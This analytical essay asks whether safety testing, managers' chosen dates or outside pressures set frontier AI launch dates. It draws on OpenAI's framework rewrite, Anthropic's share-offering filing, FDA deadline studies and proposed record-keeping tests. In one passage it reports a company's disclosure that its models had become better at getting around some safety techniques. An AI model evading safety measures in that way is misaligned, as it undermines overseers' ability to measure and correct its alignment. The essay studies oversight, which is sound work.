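A company that never changed its safety rules would also be worrying, because it wrote them before it knew what its models would do. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were now reaching the critical levels that were only hypothetical when OpenAI wrote the framework.

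The timing looks suspicious. OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, and the existing framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI let Astra work continue if it met the new security requirements, rather than stopping it all. A strict reader of the old rule could call that a partial waiver.

But OpenAI slowed Astra before it announced the rewrite, and it later classified the model as Critical. Managers who wanted to avoid the delay would have done better to change the definition first. Most of the changes OpenAI described also made its practice stricter. Its monitoring used to leave out some training and test runs in which models used tools, but it now covers all of them for the most capable models. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected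 to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, at least during development. Axios reported that Toner, who had reason to distrust OpenAI's assurances about reviews, called the August pause a positive sign.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the new framework would keep the obligation to pause at Critical. If it drops that obligation, the next model as dangerous as Astra could launch sooner than Astra did under the old rule, no matter how good the new monitoring is.

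The most useful test of any such change is whether it makes a model already waiting easier to launch. Google's reported change did, since Bard came out about three months later. OpenAI's change after the GPT-4o update did the opposite. It added reasons to refuse a launch, and the company had already admitted a mistake. Anthropic's change is harder to classify. It loosened the rule, but the company gave a reason that applies to any model and held back its most capable one soon afterwards.

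Companies can also keep a rule but not follow it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation eleven days after Astra went to its first customers. If the group is right, OpenAI did not delay the release to publish the missing assessments.

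California law now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company can still weaken its framework a month before a launch that would have violated it, but it must publicly explain any important change within 30 days, and others can compare that explanation with the launch date.

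## What records and tests would show which step sets the date

The three accounts imply different outcomes when testing overruns, when a rival launches, when a company adds testers, and when a model crosses a capability threshold.

| What to measure | If safety work sets the date | If managers fix the date first | If chips, rivals or governments set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing that needs longer than planned | Launch moves by about as much | Launch stays, and testers drop or shorten tests | Launch stays, because testing had slack |
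| Launches within days of a rival's | About as many as chance would produce | More than chance, if managers watch rivals | More than chance, if rivals set the date |
| Extra testers | Earlier launch | Same date, more tests completed | Same date, more slack |
| Models just above a capability threshold | Longer wait between training and launch | Same wait, more rushed testing | Longer wait only if the model also needs more chips or a government review |

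Planned and actual testing times are the most direct evidence, but it matters whether the plan came before the launch date was chosen. If managers choose a date and testers then write a one-week plan to fit it, testing takes a week as planned and doesn't appear to have been cut short. A better starting point is the time testers asked for before they knew the date. That figure can still be too high, because testers may ask for more time than they need if they expect managers to cut their request.

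Launches close to a rival's are easy to count but hard to interpret. Managers evidently think about rivals when they discuss dates. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). But launches also coincide by accident. Suppose a company has three rivals, each launching a model every 60 days without regard to the others. The period from a week before to a week after any given day covers 15 days.

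Chance of at least one rival launch in that period = 1 − (1 − 15/60)³ ≈ 58%

More than half of the company's launches would then fall within a week of a rival's even if no company reacted to the others. Launches whose date changed after a rival's announcement would be more useful evidence. If a company brought a launch forward without cutting any tests, the safety work had time to spare. If it did cut tests, managers treated the testing time as negotiable.

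Adding testers comes closest to an experiment on whether safety work sets the launch date. Anthropic recently did something similar. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment. Those employees had been working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, so the move may slow development of the next model while it speeds up safety work. The next Claude could therefore launch later than planned even if safety work had been setting the date. A cleaner test would add outside contractors, or more computing power for automated tests, to some launches and not others. New testers need help from experienced ones at first, so they should join well before testing starts.

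One way to test whether a threshold delays launches is to compare models just above it with models just below it. Such models should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in waiting time at the threshold would probably be due to the safeguards it triggers. But the company itself judges which side a model falls on, and it may know the planned launch date when it does so. The comparison also needs a rule that makes a model wait. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new version of Anthropic's policy has no gate before deployment. Under that version, Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, according to *responsible scaling policy v3*. A launch therefore need not wait for the next scheduled report.

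### Two launches, each a day after sign-off

A short gap between the safety team's final sign-off and the launch doesn't by itself show that the launch was waiting for the sign-off, because a company that cuts its testing to fit a date will have a short gap too. Companies sometimes point out that a model launched only once the safety team had approved it, but that could be true in either case.

Suppose two companies have the same plan. Post-training ends on day 40, testing takes 20 days, the safety team signs off on day 60, and the model launches on day 61. At company A, post-training ends on time, but testers find a fault and need 30 days. At company B, post-training runs 12 days late. Managers keep the launch date, so the testers get only 8 days.

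| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training ends | Day 40 | Day 52 |
| Testing planned | 20 days | 20 days |
| Testing done | 30 days | 8 days |
| Final sign-off | Day 70 | Day 60 |
| Launch | Day 71 | Day 61 |
| Gap between sign-off and launch | 1 day | 1 day |
| Change from the planned launch date | 10 days late | None |

Company A launch = 40 + 30 + 1 = day 71

Company B launch = 52 + 8 + 1 = day 61

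Company B launch with full testing = 52 + 20 + 1 = day 73

Both companies can truthfully announce that they launched the day after their safety team approved the model. A company that was waiting for chips could make the same announcement, because it doesn't need the approval until the chips arrive. We would therefore expect a short gap between approval and launch under all three accounts, so finding one is weak evidence for any of them over the others.

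A long gap is more informative. If the safety team gave its final approval three weeks before the launch and did no further work on the model, something else probably held up the launch.

Comparing each sign-off with the original launch date would also distinguish the two companies, since company A's came nine days after that date and company B's came one day before it. But even company A's records might not show which step set the date. If a delivery of chips due on day 60 had also slipped to day 70, the launch would have moved to day 71 even with no fault in the model.

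### Records that would decide a case

To reconstruct a launch like these, an investigator would need:

- Every dated version of the project schedule, beginning with one from before testing started. These show when the launch date moved and what was late at the time.
- Test plans, with the time testers first asked for and any tests they later dropped.
- Sign-offs, with drafts, objections and conditions. A conditional approval on day 50 followed by a final one on day 60 may mean that the last ten days were a formality.
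- Capacity records, meaning the dates when chips arrived and how many of them the company could have used for the new model each week.
- Marketing and sales bookings, such as conference slots, press briefings and promises to customers, or the party invitations that went out before GPT-4o's final tests.

No single item on this list is enough to show which step set the date. Companies cancel conference bookings, and a schedule can be out of date or optimistic. The best evidence would probably be messages from the days when something ran late, because managers then had to choose between keeping the date and finishing the work.

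It also matters who approved the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and the resulting deployment plans are adequate, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk other developers already pose. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, thinks any company that overrides a pause should record, before the release, who decided and why. Reasons recorded then are better evidence than reasons given after the outcome of the launch is known.

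Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development activities. If it counts launch decisions among them, some of the evidence will already be in one place.

### Who could obtain them

Courts have the strongest powers to obtain records. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Murati's testimony about the review of GPT-4 Turbo came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but only two and a half years after the model came out. A judge will order a company to hand over its launch schedules only if they matter to the dispute, and may keep them sealed.

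The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States, can question a company about its filings and demand documents when it investigates whether the company misled investors. It would have reason to examine launch schedules if a company had told shareholders that safety caused a delay when the real cause was a weak product.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised a full safety review but skipped it. It can also order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024, it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of launch schedules could cover several companies at once, which a lawsuit is unlikely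 to do.

Evaluators with internal access, such as METR, could see a schedule change on the day it happened. Ortutay reported that Amodei wants a law that would place such evaluators inside AI companies to assess safety practices independently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already has a section on the timing of external reviews and the access given for them. To establish which step set the launch date, an evaluator would need access to the product calendar and chip allocations, which companies guard closely, as well as to models and safety staff. The evaluator would also need to be free to publish at least the dates. A court can compel a company to hand over records that it might not agree to show a voluntary evaluator.

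### Anthropic's share-offering filing

Anthropic disclosed its plans to sell shares in a registration statement filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in such a document, so it deserves more trust than a blog post. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. If that happens, testers will need more time to reach the same confidence or will have to accept less.

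According to Sharma, Anthropic disclosed that before each release, a team analyses whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case, and its assessments may lead it to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. This confirms that Anthropic treats the review as something that can stop a launch, but the word "may" doesn't show how many launches, if any, these reviews have delayed.

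Anthropic was more specific about training. It had delayed the pretraining of a frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), it did not identify the model, give the dates or disclose whether a launch had moved. This may be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, which was also partly about protecting weights, or an earlier one, and a date in the filing would have settled which. If it is the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before the run was due to begin in November, which would be good evidence of a real change of plan.

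EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Lawyers have good reason to list every possible loss in a filing, so the warning doesn't show that such losses are common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was instead understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the delay in training and the pause on general releases, so either the filing was a poor guide to the company's intentions or those intentions changed.

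According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty would legally allow Anthropic's directors to delay a launch at some financial loss, but would not require them to.

Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. A rough version is possible from outside. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which has 92 days, at $16.8 billion. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, the lost revenue would be:

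$16.8 billion × 10% × 90/92 ≈ $1.6 billion

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily survive the loss, though it also has enormous computing bills. Managers would probably worry more about customers who switched to a rival and stayed there. The company's own version of this calculation would help an investigator, because it should list the customer promises and computing bookings that depended on the launch date.

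### Drug reviews and their deadlines

Researchers have studied whether deadlines affect safety reviews in the drug industry, where the dates are public. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. Congress shortened the standard period to ten months in 1997 and kept six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

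KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that the FDA aimed to meet the deadline for 90% of new drugs, though no law required it to. Average review times still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Both averages exceeded the deadlines, partly because the agency could meet a deadline by asking for more evidence, which started another round of review.

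In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the approval times of new drugs reviewed since 1950. Once the deadlines began, approvals became concentrated in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting the safety problems that emerged once patients were taking them.

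| Later problem | Odds ratio, approved just before a deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 1% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 5% of those approved just before a deadline would be. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large.

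FDA officials wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the link to safety problems was not statistically significant after they corrected the errors. The researchers revised their analysis and stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

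The bunching is the firmer result, because it appeared after the deadlines did and is hard to explain otherwise. The link to later harm has a plausible alternative explanation. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline on the difficult ones, which would cause more harm whatever the schedule. Hurry and difficulty could both contribute, and approval dates alone can't separate their effects.

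*How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study of drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, ran into a similar problem. It found that the share later withdrawn for safety did not change from one five-year period to the next. Reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%. If the authorities had become better at spotting harm but the share withdrawn stayed the same, one possible reason is that reviews before approval had become less strict. The study concludes that choosing between the possible explanations would require the regulator's internal documents.

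### An equivalent study of AI launches

The study would need a complete list of launches, including models the company withheld, with the launch date planned for each before testing began. Researchers could then check whether sign-offs cluster just before the planned date, as company B's did, or often come after it, as company A's did. Most of the data needed for a similar study of drugs is public. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers every new drug the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022, including review times and the special pathways that more than half of them used. For AI models, outsiders know the launch date and sometimes the testing window, but they rarely know the date the company originally planned.

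The study would also need the same measure of harm for every model, such as the number of serious faults found in the first 90 days after launch. Researchers couldn't wait as long as they do with drugs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a finding that only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and by then an AI company will have replaced its model many times. Popular models also attract more people looking for faults, so the researchers would have to adjust for each model's number of users. To tell whether faults came from hurried testing or from a difficult model, they would need the testers to record before launch how risky they thought the model was.

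Even with perfect records, there may be too few launches to tell whether rushed models have more faults. Suppose researchers collect 30 launches, of which 10 had their testing cut. Serious faults appear in 3 of those 10 and in 2 of the other 20, so the rate is three times as high among the rushed models. If rushing made no difference, chance would still put at least 3 of the 5 faulty models in the rushed group about 19% of the time. With 300 launches and the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, but collecting that many would take years, and the way companies test would change in the meantime.

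Researchers could partly address this by studying individual tests, since each launch involves dozens and each has a planned and an actual length. However, tests on the same model share a deadline, so fifty of them provide much less evidence than fifty separate launches would. To disclose planned dates without helping rivals, a company could give METR or another outside body a sealed copy of its schedule and test plan before testing starts, to be opened a month after launch.
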